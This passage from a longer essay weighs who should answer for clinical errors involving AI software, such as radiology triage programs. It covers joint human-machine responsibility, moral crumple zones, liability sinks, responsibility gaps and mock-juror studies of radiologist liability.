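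Hanson argues that people and the tools they use can be responsible together, but he does not claim that a computer is responsible by itself. He imagines two people who conspire to kill a third. One lures the victim into the street and the other runs him down with a car. Hanson accepts that responsibility requires knowing what one is doing and being free to refrain, and that only the conspirators met these conditions. But he argues that it also requires the killing to have happened, which would have been impossible without the car. He concludes that the responsibility lies with the conspirators and the car together.

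An earlier version of this view, Hanson's *The anachronism of moral individualism and the responsibility of extended agency* (2008), treated moral responsibility as a kind of causal responsibility. The philosopher Ronald Giere objected in *Human moral responsibility is moral responsibility enough* (2008) that an object does not become morally responsible just because the outcome could not have happened without it. Hanson's own murder case supports Giere, because the killing could not have happened without the victim either, and nobody would hold the victim partly responsible. Hanson allows for ignoring things that are trivial or always present, such as the model of the car or the force of gravity, but this exception does not cover a murder victim.

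Hanson also argues from the way responsibility grows. A woman might ride a bicycle as a child, drive a car at sixteen and later become president, with the power to order a nuclear attack. She is the same person throughout, so Hanson thinks only a change in the responsible subject, from woman-with-bicycle to woman-with-weapons, can explain why her responsibility has increased so much. But a simpler explanation is that she can now do far more damage.

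Hanson is more persuasive about cases in which nobody can tell the contributions apart. A person's conduct results from genes, upbringing, training and passing moods, but people hold the whole person responsible rather than dividing the blame among these. He wants to hold people and learning machines responsible together in the same way once their contributions can no longer be separated. Hospitals do face this problem. But even if a tribunal can't calculate how much the radiologist, the manufacturer and the hospital each contributed, it can question them separately, which it can't do with a person's genes or upbringing.

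Hanson also concedes that his theory does not use "responsibility" in its usual sense. A radiologist and a program may well be jointly responsible in his sense, but this would not give a patient anyone new to question.

### Groups that decide

Companies are a more promising precedent than cars, because people already hold them accountable. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organized group can be an agent whose judgments are not simply those of its members. Suppose three doctors must decide whether to operate on a tumor. They agree they should operate only if the tumor is removable and the patient is strong enough for surgery.

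| | Removable? | Strong enough? | Operate? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surgeon | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Oncologist | Yes | No | No |
| Anesthetist | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the three doctors vote on each of the two conditions and act on the results, they will operate, even though two of them think they shouldn't. An investigator who knew only what each doctor thought about operating would have predicted that they wouldn't. The decision therefore depends on the group's procedure as well as on its members' opinions.

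List and Pettit think it makes sense to hold a group responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can form a judgment about the options and controls which one it takes. The members remain responsible for their own parts. One could argue that the pair meets these conditions with every scan, since it has to choose what to report, forms a view from the images and the software's flag, and determines what the report says.

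Whether groups can be responsible is disputed. Hakli and Mäkelä write in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* that, on the standard view, only adult human beings can be responsible, which excludes companies as well as robots. But courts fine companies, and a company can explain its conduct and change its rules, so it can be accountable in Bovens's sense whether or not it has a conscience. This reasoning applies to the pair only if the pair is enough like a company.

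The most direct proposal for medicine, in *Algorithmic Authority & the Clinical Standard of Care* (Aiersilan, 2026), is to treat the "AI-physician dyad" as "the singular responsible diagnostic entity". The program would analyze the patient's data and rank the possible diagnoses. The physician would also see the original data and would have to justify accepting or overriding the result. The final decision would belong to the dyad.

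Aiersilan gives two reasons worth considering. First, a doctor's premature diagnosis and a language model's invented fact are both stated confidently on poor evidence, so it may be better to guard against both errors with one procedure. Second, the law treats a doctor's negligence, a hospital's liability for its staff and a product's defects as separate questions, which are awkward to apply when a diagnosis emerges from an exchange between doctor and software.

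However, Aiersilan also makes the physician the "ultimate interpretive authority" and leaves "formal moral responsibility" with her. She would write the justification, and it is hard to see who else would defend it before a tribunal. Aiersilan does not explain how a dyad would respond to a complaint or pay damages. Requiring physicians to justify how they use a program's advice could be a good rule, but it applies to physicians, and a hospital could adopt it without holding the dyad responsible for anything.

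### Did the pair decide?

Clinicians and software make decisions jointly less often than defenders of this idea suggest. The strict test for a joint decision excludes almost every scan that a radiologist reads with a yes-or-no classifier.

Kropp and Renner point out that people authorized the software. This does not fully answer the premise, because a court set up by a government still makes its own decisions. But a hospital that buys a triage program usually authorizes the radiologist to write reports and the program to flag scans and reorder the list, without authorizing the two as a unit to decide anything.

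A hospital can go further and tell its staff to act on a program's output, as the Danish hospital with the knee X-rays did. The project team there kept a wrong diagnosis quiet and continued the procedure. If the radiographer and the program had been held responsible for the diagnosis as a pair, the team would not have had to explain either decision.

It is also unclear what kind of agent the pair is. In *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025) adopt a distinction between an extended agent, written A[E], and a collective agent, A+E. A taxi driver who has come to depend on a navigation app is an extended agent. She and the app do not collaborate, because the app has no autonomy. In another example, a smartwatch warns Ilari, a young athlete with ADHD, when he is becoming anxious, so that he can calm down before he bullies his teammates. They ask whether he deserves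 more or less credit for behaving well now that it takes less effort.

If a radiologist with a triage program is an extended agent, holding the pair accountable means holding the radiologist accountable while allowing for how the program affected her judgment. That is reasonable, but it adds no other accountable party. If the pair is a collective agent, the program must be able to take part in the group's decisions and share responsibility for them. Hakli and Mäkelä argue that it can't. In their view, even a robot with all the abilities of a moral agent would lack the necessary autonomy because engineers made it what it is, and something that cannot be a moral agent cannot be partly responsible either.

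Their argument about the robot's origins can be challenged, since people do not choose their genes or upbringing either. But anyone who thinks the pair can be held accountable would still need to show that today's clinical programs have these abilities, and a program that only marks scans as suspicious does not.

### Must whoever decides also answer?

The person who makes a decision is not always the one who should answer for it. If a four-year-old decides to unplug a monitor in a hospital room, the adults who left him alone with it have to answer for that. People also answer for decisions they did not make. Bovens describes hierarchical accountability, in which the head of an organization publicly takes the blame for what subordinates did and then questions them internally.

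The premise could instead be that whoever made a decision should answer for it if they are able to. Whether the pair should answer would then depend on whether it is able to. Even if it is, other people may have to answer too. *Extended cognition, personal responsibility, and relational autonomy* (2010) raises the question of whether extended entities could bear responsibility "in addition to or in place of" individuals. Holding the pair accountable in addition to the clinician, the hospital and the manufacturer would do little harm, but holding it accountable in their place would leave a patient worse off unless the pair could do for the patient what they can.

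### Can the pair answer?

Suppose a radiologist working a night shift with a triage program misses a bleed, and the patient's family complains a year later. By then, the vendor has released three updates and the radiologist has moved to another hospital, so the pair that missed the bleed no longer exists. If the department has 12 radiologists who have each worked with all four versions, it has had 48 different pairs since that night.

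The radiologist is still alive and the vendor may have kept the old version of the program, so an investigator might be able to question the radiologist and rerun the program. But the investigator would be examining the two separately, and would need help from whoever holds the old software.

Only the clinician can speak for the pair. Two physicians who disagree about a diagnosis can exchange arguments, as Ammeling and colleagues point out, but a doctor can't do this with a machine-learning program, though technical methods may help her interpret its output. She also has to justify the diagnosis to the patient, and while she can explain why she dismissed a flag, she can't explain why the program raised it.

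This objection is weaker for language-model assistants, which can answer questions about their advice at length. But their explanations can be incomplete, and if the vendor has replaced the model since the consultation, the family would be questioning one that didn't give the advice.

The pair also has nothing to lose, because it has no bank account, license or reputation separate from those of the people and companies involved. Legislators could create a fund or require insurance for it, and the legal scholars Anna Beckers and Gunther Teubner have proposed a form of legal responsibility for human-machine associations. A patient could get compensation from a fund, but not an explanation of what happened.

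Hanson answers the objection that nobody punishes machines. He argues that people have to decide that someone is responsible before they choose a punishment, so the lack of a punishment proves nothing about responsibility. He adds that some penalties already break up an offending relationship between a person and a thing, as when a parent takes a toy away from a child who misuses it or a court suspends a reckless driver's license. A hospital could similarly stop a particular radiologist from using a program if the two performed badly together.

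Separating the radiologist from the program might protect patients, and it is probably the best candidate for a consequence that falls on the pair itself. But Bovens distinguishes accountability from control, which includes any way of directing behavior. A hospital that switches off a program has exercised control, but it has held someone to account only if that person had to explain their conduct. Separation does not penalize the program, so if it penalizes anyone, it penalizes the radiologist rather than the pair.

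The pair comes closest to being accountable in its ability to change. At the Nairobi clinics, both the clinicians and the program changed, and measuring either alone would have missed part of what happened. That is a good reason to test them together, but it was the managers who started the campaign and adjusted the program who could explain the changes.

That the pair lasts only briefly and speaks only through the clinician would not be enough to rule out holding it accountable. A surgical team may exist for one operation, and a company speaks only through its employees, all of whom it may eventually replace. A comparison of the pair with teams and companies has to cover all the conditions for accountability.

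| Condition | Surgical team | Company | Clinician-software pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lasting identity | Often brief, but the members remain | Survives changes of staff | May end with a shift or an update |
| Knowledge | Members can tell one another what they know | Can search its files and question its staff | Clinician often can't find out why the program gave its output |
| Control | Members can object or stop | Managers can change how it works | Clinician can override an output but usually can't change the program |
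| Giving reasons | Each member can speak | Has people authorized to speak for it | Clinician can speak only for her own part |
| Consequences and change | Members can lose their licenses or retrain | Can pay damages and adopt new rules | No assets; others can separate or alter its parts |

When a surgical team leaves a sponge in a patient, an investigator can ask the nurse about the count and the surgeon about the decision to close the wound. This is possible even after the team has disbanded, because its members can still be questioned. A company can answer for an error even after the people involved have left, because it has property, records and rules about who may act for it. A radiologist and a program have neither arrangement, because the program can't speak for itself and no rule gives the radiologist the right to speak for both.

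In a large organization, it can be difficult to find out who contributed what, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. He describes several ways for a forum to deal with it. The forum can hold the organization accountable as a body, start with the person at the top, or examine each individual's contribution, as disciplinary tribunals do with doctors. It can also pick any member and hold that person accountable for everything the group did. Bovens finds this last approach hard to reconcile with modern ideas of guilt, except in special cases such as a small cabinet of ministers.

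In practice, holding the pair accountable would probably mean holding the radiologist accountable for both. Only she could appear before a tribunal, and it could easily end up judging her for the software's conduct as well as her own, even though shared responsibility seemed kinder to her.

### Noah's wristband

Kropp and Renner argue that responsibility arises within a network of people, devices and institutions, and that nobody can attribute it to "discrete actors", human or digital. They would therefore reject the choice between holding the pair accountable and holding its members accountable. Their main case is Noah, the boy whose hand-washing became a compulsion. It is a discussion example based on two research projects on the use of sensors in child psychotherapy.

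Five years after the pandemic began, Noah is finally in therapy, and researchers invite his family to test a smart wristband. It measures his skin conductance and heart rate variability. When his stress rises, it reminds him with a gentle impulse to use what he has learned in therapy before the urge to wash takes over. The therapists hope it will support him between weekly 45-minute sessions. His mother hopes for a calmer household, while his father worries about dependence on a device that nobody has fully validated.

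Everyone involved has only partial control. The therapists know little about how the software processes the signals. Engineers must balance accuracy against cost when choosing sensors, and may reuse code with restrictions they don't know about. The band may change its own thresholds as it learns. Even if the band works as intended, the family might start avoiding whatever sets it off, which the therapists would regard as harmful because avoidance would reinforce Noah's fears.

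Suppose a badly calibrated band gives no signal during Noah's worst hours. The therapists take the quiet record as a sign of progress and reduce his sessions, and he gets much worse. Who could his parents turn to? Kropp and Renner ask more generally to whom people can attribute errors, who is liable and to whom one can appeal, but they say they do not attempt "a definitive answer" on how to organize responsibility.

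They offer seven guidelines instead. For example, developers should keep the design open to revision and continuously validate its calibration, and therapists should be able to judge a patient's progress without the sensor data. Noah might never have relapsed if everyone had followed them. The guidelines are useful for forward-looking responsibility, but his parents now need someone who must explain what happened and may face consequences for it.

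Kropp and Renner warn that therapists, technicians and families may each assume that someone else will take responsibility. They call attributions of responsibility indispensable, even if these are partly a "productive fiction". Noah's case shows how such a fiction can do harm. As a small child, he came to believe he was partly responsible for protecting his family from infection, although he had no real means of doing it. A hospital that makes a doctor responsible for everything a program does may be putting her in a similar position.

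But although their case shows that nobody controlled the whole network, people could still have had definite duties within it. An engineer could explain how the company tested the band on children, for whom Kropp and Renner say comparative data are limited. A therapist could explain why the record seemed to justify reducing the sessions, and the leaders of the study could explain why they thought the band was ready. The parents could question each of them about their own part, though none could answer for the whole outcome.

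Kropp and Renner say that people can deliberately change technology while technology cannot change itself, and they want accountability to match the control that developers and users have. Applying that principle to Noah's case would mean naming particular people and organizations, which their theory was supposed to rule out.

### Shared agency without shared responsibility

In *AI, agency and responsibility*, Johnson and Verdicchio (2018) take a middle view, accepting that people and artifacts produce outcomes together but holding that only people are responsible for them. They developed their idea of triadic agency using the Volkswagen emissions fraud as an example. Software in the company's diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced emissions during the test. In normal driving, emissions rose to as much as 40 times the legal limit.

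In Johnson and Verdicchio's analysis, Volkswagen's managers were the users, who wanted a car that would pass the emissions test and still perform well. The engineers were the designers, and the software was the artifact. All three were part of the agency that produced the fraud because it required each of them, but the software had no intentions and therefore no responsibility. The same would be true of an advanced AI that had designed the cheating software. An investigator would then have to ask who commissioned that AI, who built it and what limits they set.

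They defend this by appealing to the purpose of responsibility, which they call "a mechanism for motivating people to behave in particular ways". Responsibility should therefore fall on those who can make harm less likely. This reason is easier to apply than theories of intention, and it explains why blaming a triage program would be pointless. The manufacturer could alter the program after a missed bleed, but it would do so because it was under pressure itself.

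On this view, Noah's parents could address the people who commissioned the wristband and the people who designed it. That is a better answer than Kropp and Renner's, but the triad can leave out the person who operates the technology. Johnson and Verdicchio use "user" for whoever commissions it, which for the head-scan program would be the hospital's management. A version for hospitals would have to add the radiologist who looks at the flags and signs the reports.

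The triad also does not determine how to divide responsibility among the people in it. Clinical errors seldom involve intent to deceive, so the dispute is more likely to be about who was careless. Even at Volkswagen, where someone did intend to cheat, top managers said the engineers had decided on the software themselves, although the managers had set the targets. A hospital and a software company would have a similar incentive to blame someone else, and the radiologist is easy to blame because her name is on the report.

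## Holding the clinician accountable

A radiologist's name on a report makes her easy to blame, but it also helps the patient. If she missed a bleed, the family can see who read the scan and ask her what happened. The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before anyone acts on them, as Toro-Tobon notes, and there are good reasons to give clinicians this role.

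### Why the clinician should answer

Clinicians have duties to patients that other people don't have. Giubilini (2025), in *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, points out that people who enter a health profession accept a duty of care and a duty to pursue the patient's best interest. He draws on the philosopher Maximilian Kiener to explain why someone with such a duty may have to answer for a harm without being to blame. In an example from Bernard Williams, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own, yet he ought to apologize to the family and explain what happened. Someone who opens a door and breaks a vase behind it owes no such explanation. For Kiener, the difference is that drivers must guard against hitting people, whereas nobody has to guard against vases behind doors.

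A radiologist is like the driver. If she had a part in missing a bleed, she should explain the miss to the family, even if any careful colleague would have missed the bleed too.

A clinician can also refuse the program's advice. *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) cites National Health Service guidance in England that requires a healthcare professional to make the final decision. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci argues that anyone who delegates a task remains responsible for the result. In his view, hospital staff who let a program allocate scarce resources by a weighted lottery are as responsible as if they had thrown darts at a weighted board. Lang and colleagues reply that this argument doesn't fit their "deferential radiologist", who gave up his correct suspicion of cancer because the program had a better record than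 his. They say he was trying to work out which of them was more likely to be right, rather than leaving the program to carry out a decision he had already made.

*Beyond diagnostic accuracy*, a review of AI in gastroenterology, leaves ultimate responsibility with professionals and their institutions because an algorithm can't accept it. Doctors often can't explain why a program gave its output, but this may not stop them from explaining their own decisions. Alex London, whom Lang and colleagues cite, observes that doctors already rely on overall impressions that they barely document and on drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands. Mishra, in *Black-box AI in Medicine*, argues that hospitals can use AI accountably without understanding a model's reasoning. A doctor who prescribes a poorly understood drug can still describe the trials that supported it and why it suited the patient.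 Similarly, a radiologist could explain what she saw in the images and, if someone has given her the figures, how often the program's flags are right.

Finally, a clinician who expects to answer for a decision may take more care over it. Lang and colleagues worry that clinicians who disown a program's errors will start to rubber-stamp its recommendations. This prediction is plausible, but they did not test it.

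Radiologists disagree about who should answer for harm involving AI. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility, and another 41% favored sharing it with the manufacturer.

### Moral crumple zones

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a human operator can similarly protect a technology, by absorbing the blame for a failure they had little control over.

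One of her examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators relied on a reading from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although the operators had acted on misleading information and managers had put up with a clogging pipe for weeks.

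In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly by hand. They raised the nose when they should have lowered it, and all 228 people on board died. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus planes, where pilots monitor systems more than they fly. Airbus knew the sensors could freeze and had begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced those on this plane. American news reports focused on the pilots. In the United States, a federal rule makes the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, however much of the flying the computer does.

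Elish also describes a medical case in which the operator escaped blame. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while showing the technician that it had not delivered the dose. The press blamed the computer. Elish suggests that this was partly because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. She expects moral crumple zones to form mainly right after a highly publicized accident.

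Missed bleeds rarely make the news, so press coverage is less of a threat to a radiologist than it was to the pilots. But few missed bleeds will get months of technical inquiry either, and the radiologist's name is the only one an investigator will find if they read only the report.

Elish studied how the press, the public and official reports assign blame, mainly in the United States. The two famous accidents she examined can't show how often blame falls on the wrong person, and the operators weren't blameless, since the pilots did stall the plane. The idea is best understood as a warning that blame can be out of proportion to control, so anyone who applies it to a clinician has to show how much control she had. A radiologist who has the full images usually has more control than the operators at Three Mile Island did, at least over her own reading, but no more than they did over how the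 manufacturer designed the equipment.

### Liability sinks

Lawton and colleagues make a related argument about the law. They fear that clinicians will become "liability sinks", absorbing legal liability for a program's advice as a heat sink draws unwanted heat away from a machine. In their example, a program recommends starting a patient with diabetes on insulin. The doctor may not know that the program is less accurate for some ethnic groups, and its advice may make her doubt her own assessment. She may be liable whether she accepts the recommendation or replaces it with her own decision.

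The clinician is the easiest person to sue. In England and Wales, a patient who blames the software has to identify and prove a defect in it, which is difficult and expensive. An ordinary negligence claim against the clinician requires less evidence. The clinician's employer will often pay the damages, but only if the court first finds the clinician at fault.

Besides risking financial loss, clinicians involved in a patient's injury can suffer depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress, and some have killed themselves. Many cope by learning from what went wrong. Lawton and colleagues think that this will be harder if nobody can explain the program's error, and that some clinicians will turn the program off.

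The article is a warning and does not document cases. Its lead author runs clinical AI at a group of English hospitals, and his declaration of interests describes him as "a potential liability sink".

### Is there a responsibility gap?

If it is unfair to blame the clinician, perhaps nobody is to blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a responsibility gap. As Lang and colleagues reconstruct his argument, it runs:

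1. People often cannot control or predict a machine that learns while it is operating.
2. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she can sufficiently control and predict it.
3. So nobody is responsible for what such machines do.

Giubilini discusses one of Matthias's examples, a program for diagnosing lung cancer. Its developers designed it to miss as few cancers as possible, so it raises more false alarms. A healthy patient might then suffer distress, expense and the side effects of unnecessary treatment, with nobody responsible.

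This example is weaker than it looks, because someone chose to accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer cancers and can explain that choice. The first step of the argument also applies to only a few authorized devices, because most of them do not seem to learn during use.

Lang and colleagues therefore base their argument on opacity rather than learning. Even the developers of a fixed program may be unable to explain why it misjudged a particular patient. Lang and colleagues think this creates four gaps, and they want different people to fill them.

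| Gap | What is hard to do with an opaque program | Who should take it on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anticipatory | Foresee which patients it will get wrong | Developers |
| Explanatory | Tell a patient why it gave its output | Clinicians and hospitals |
| Retrospective accountability | Answer for harm it has already contributed to | Clinicians and hospitals |
| Corrective | Prevent the same error from happening again | Developers |

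In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that any such gap exists. John Danaher summarizes his argument as a dilemma in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022). If responsibility for the harm can be traced to people, they are responsible and there is no gap. If it can't, and a machine is not the kind of thing one can blame, then it was a mistake to demand that someone be responsible, and again there is no gap.

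The first half of the dilemma probably covers many hospital cases, because someone chose the threshold, bought the program or decided not to tell staff about its errors. The case of the deferential radiologist tests the second half if the developers checked the program properly and the radiologist had good reason to trust it. Tigard could then call the patient's death a tragedy for which nobody is to blame. Lang and colleagues think this leaves the patient's family without the explanation and redress they deserve.

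Kiener's example of the lorry driver suggests that both sides are partly right. There may be nobody to blame, as Tigard could accept, but the radiologist still had a duty to the patient and should explain what he did. The remaining gap is smaller than Matthias feared and is mostly a lack of knowledge, since making someone responsible for explaining the program's output does not enable them to explain it.

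### Taking responsibility willingly

Lang and colleagues want people to take on responsibility for harms that are not, strictly speaking, their fault. Following Kiener, they argue that someone can do this by saying "it was my fault", much as people sometimes do to settle a dispute. The deferential radiologist would tell the family that he did not recommend a biopsy because he relied on technology that rarely makes mistakes, and that he is sorry. The hospital would help with the family's costs, and the developer would use the error to improve the program.

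Lang and colleagues argue that developers and hospitals should accept responsibility even for errors that weren't their fault, because they chose to make and use a program knowing that it would sometimes err in ways nobody could foresee or explain. They call accepting this responsibility "forced supererogation", a term from the philosopher Shlomo Cohen. Normally a person can do more than duty requires or do just enough. In a forced case, doing just enough is not an option, so a person who doesn't do the praiseworthy thing does something wrong, though not blameworthy.

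Sharing responsibility in this way should keep it from falling entirely on the clinician, but the proposal relies heavily on goodwill. Lang and colleagues consider the company blameless, so it is unclear what would persuade it to take part if it refused. A doctor who faces the family will find it much harder to refuse. If she apologizes and the company doesn't, she will have taken all the responsibility on herself.

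Patients might also treat her apology as an admission of negligence. Lang and colleagues reply that a program that makes diagnosis more accurate should reduce errors and therefore doctors' overall liability. Liability may not fall, however, if jurors judge a doctor more harshly for missing something that a program had flagged.

### What mock jurors decided

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested this in a study published in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2025. They recruited 1,334 adults from the general public and asked them to imagine being jurors in a lawsuit against a radiologist. One group of participants read about a missed brain bleed and the other about a missed cancer. Within each group, chance determined what they learned about AI. They then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table gives the share who sided with the patient, using figures from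 AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

| What participants read | Missed bleed | Missed cancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No mention of AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too; 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it; 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

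A radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had flagged got about 17 percentage points less support than one who missed it without AI. When the AI had also missed the bleed, support did not differ clearly from the level without AI.

Telling participants about the AI's error rates helped the radiologist in the bleed case. In the cancer case, the changes were only six or seven points, which chance could easily produce in groups of this size. A 50% error rate among flags is realistic, since 44% of flags were false in the earlier worked example of a head-scan program.

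Bernstein suggests in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that people tend to think of AI as magic and become more sympathetic to the radiologist when they learn that AI makes mistakes. This explanation fits the false flags well but the 1% figure less well, because such a low error rate sounds impressive. Participants may instead have reasoned that a bleed missed by such a good program must have been hard to see.

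Hindsight probably matters too. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who wrote in the 1990s that once someone points out an abnormality and jurors can see it, they find it hard to excuse a radiologist for missing it. If the radiologist used AI, the software may have flagged the abnormality before she signed the report.

The same team's next experiment, published in *Nature Health* in 2026, varied how the radiologist worked. Participants read about a 50-year-old patient with signs of a stroke, whose doctors needed to rule out bleeding before giving a drug that could make it worse. The AI flagged the scan, but the radiologist reported no bleed, and the patient suffered permanent brain damage after receiving the drug. In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan once, knowing about the flag. In the other, the radiologist looked once without the AI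 and again after seeing the flag.

AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that 106 of the 142 participants (75%) who were told the radiologist read the images once found a breach of the duty of care, compared with 74 of the 140 (53%) who were told the radiologist read them twice. The second figure is close to the 56% who sided with the patient in the earlier study when there was no AI, so the second reading seems to have removed most of the extra blame associated with using AI.

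Participants may have valued the radiologist's independent first opinion or just the extra effort. We can't tell which from the study, because no participant read about a radiologist who looked twice after seeing the flag. The difference matters because the double reading that protects a radiologist in court may not protect patients. In the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, people who committed to an answer before seeing the program's advice were still misled by it.

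Other experiments concern treatment. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked US adults about a doctor who chose a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer after an AI program recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high. The doctor either accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with new participants, including 248 German physicians. Judges in Germany rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, so physicians' opinions matter more there than those of lay jurors.

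Both teams compared doctors who accepted a recommendation with those who rejected it. But a doctor who rejects a recommendation for the standard dose gives the nonstandard one, so the doctors being compared also gave different treatments. Grouping the ratings by the dose the patient received separates the effect of rejecting the recommendation from the effect of the dose.

| Participants and dose given | With the AI's advice | Against it |
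| --- | --- | --- |
| US adults 2020, standard | 5.77 | 4.55 |
| US adults 2020, nonstandard | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults 2023, standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| US adults 2023, nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German physicians, standard | 6.03 | 5.79 |
| German physicians, nonstandard | 6.07 | 5.31 |

In 2020, going against the AI lowered the rating by 1.22 points whichever dose the doctor gave. In 2023, it lowered US adults' ratings by 0.42 points, about a third as much. The German physicians were more lenient overall, and their penalty for going against the AI was statistically significant only for the nonstandard dose. German lay people, whom Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed, showed a clear penalty only for the standard dose, at 0.30 points.

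Participants rated accepting and rejecting nonstandard AI advice about equally, so Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that a doctor is free to do either. The regrouped figures suggest another explanation for the similar ratings. A doctor who rejects such advice gains credit for giving standard care but loses about as much for going against the AI.

All these participants read a short description and answered alone. Real jurors hear experts from both sides and discuss the case, and most malpractice claims never reach a jury. But Tobia and colleagues point out that lawyers consider what a jury would probably decide when they settle cases.

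### Does blame make clinicians agree with the software?

Baird says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have an incentive to go along with AI, since contradicting it and being wrong will count against them. A radiologist who sees nothing wrong on a flagged scan can order another test to be safe. The patient then has the worry and discomfort of follow-up, which also costs money.

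Toro-Tobon gives an example from thyroid care. A doctor judges a nodule to be a harmless cyst on ultrasound, but an AI program flags it as highly suspicious. If she follows the program, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to reassure the patient and document her reasons, and she risks a lawsuit if the program is right.

In the experiments, jurors judged a radiologist more harshly if she missed something the AI had flagged. If the AI had missed it too, that did not clearly protect her unless jurors knew how rarely its negative results were wrong. These results suggest that fear of blame should make radiologists more willing to accept a flag, but not much more willing to trust an unflagged scan.

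This effect on clinicians is so far an inference, because the experiments measured the judgments of people who were not treating anyone. Tacconelli and colleagues acknowledge that physicians don't choose treatments by calculating their liability, though hospital policies and insurers may influence them indirectly. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey in which just over half of breast imaging specialists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress, but this doesn't show that they report scans differently. Theta, the Danish radiologist who began recalling women because of a middling risk score, behaved as the theory predicts, but Galsgaard and Buch do not attribute this to fear of blame.

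Lawton and colleagues expect clinicians to stop using the software, while Baird expects them to agree with it. Both could happen, because a radiologist who does either leaves no record of disagreeing with the software. Some hospitals keep AI findings permanently with the images, and others presumably don't. A hospital could test Baird's prediction by keeping the findings for a random half of its scans, telling radiologists which half, and comparing how often they override the software.

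If radiologists do agree with the program more often to avoid blame, the effects could build up. They would get less practice relying on their own judgment. If a developer later retrained the program on their reports, a cautious "possible bleed" on a clean scan would count as evidence that the false flag was right. The program might then flag more such scans, giving radiologists even more reason to agree with it.

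### When blame would be fair

It is fair to blame a clinician for an error involving software only if she could realistically have avoided it. To do so, she needs time, information, the skill to do the task unaided, and real power to override the program.

In the head-scan example, the program flags 222 of every 1,000 scans. If a second look at each flagged scan took four minutes, it would add almost 15 hours to about 147 hours of reading. Bernstein acknowledges this trade-off in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) and leaves each practice to decide whether the legal protection is worth the extra time. But a practice that chooses a single reading to save time can't fairly blame its radiologists for not taking a second look.

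The information she needs includes how often the program is wrong in her own hospital and for which patients. The doctor in the diabetes example can't allow for a weakness that nobody has told her about. But a clinician can still be at fault for not knowing. Lang and colleagues use the philosopher Holly Smith's term "benighting act" for a blameworthy act that leaves a person unable to know what she should. A radiologist would commit one by skipping the training session on the program's errors.

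To be fairly blamed for an error, a clinician must also be able to tell when the program is wrong. The Danish radiographers who passed on a program's diagnoses of knee X-rays had never trained to make such diagnoses, so blaming them for a subtle error would have been unfair from the start. The case of a radiologist who lost the skill after years of using the software is harder to judge. She has a professional duty to stay competent, but a hospital that never lets her read a scan unaided has made that duty very hard to fulfill.

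A clinician has little power to override the program if accepting its advice takes one click and rejecting it takes a written justification, or if her managers question her for disagreeing often. Lawton and colleagues suggest changing what the program provides. For instance, it could predict how each treatment would affect the patient and leave the doctor and patient to choose. They think doctors would be more comfortable accepting liability for such a decision. This would give the doctor more of a role, but a wrong prediction that she has no way to check could still mislead her.

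The resident who clicked past the overdose alert at the UCSF children's hospital met some of these conditions. She could have recognized the overdose and canceled the order, but she had little time and was used to pointless alerts. The boy's family could fairly ask her why she dismissed this one, and ask the hospital why it had let so many pointless ones reach her.

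## Sharing liability among clinicians, hospitals and developers

The boy's family could ask the resident and the hospital for an explanation, but to win compensation in court, they would have had to show that a particular person or organization was liable. A patient harmed by a missed bleed could sue the radiologist, the hospital or the developer of the triage program, and each claim has its own conditions.

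### How a joint error falls between three claims

In a negligence claim against the radiologist, the patient must show that she fell below the standard of a competent colleague and that this caused the harm. A wrong report does not prove negligence by itself. *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine*, an analysis of US law, suggests that physicians will be liable for many errors that begin with a program. They must apply the standard of care independently of the program's recommendation, and many courts have been unwilling to excuse malpractice just because a manufacturer or technician also made a mistake.

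The hospital can be liable in two ways. If it employs the radiologist, it may have to pay for her negligence even though it did nothing wrong itself, which is called vicarious liability. It can also be negligent in its own right, for example by using a blood pressure program trained on young, healthy people when most of its patients are elderly.

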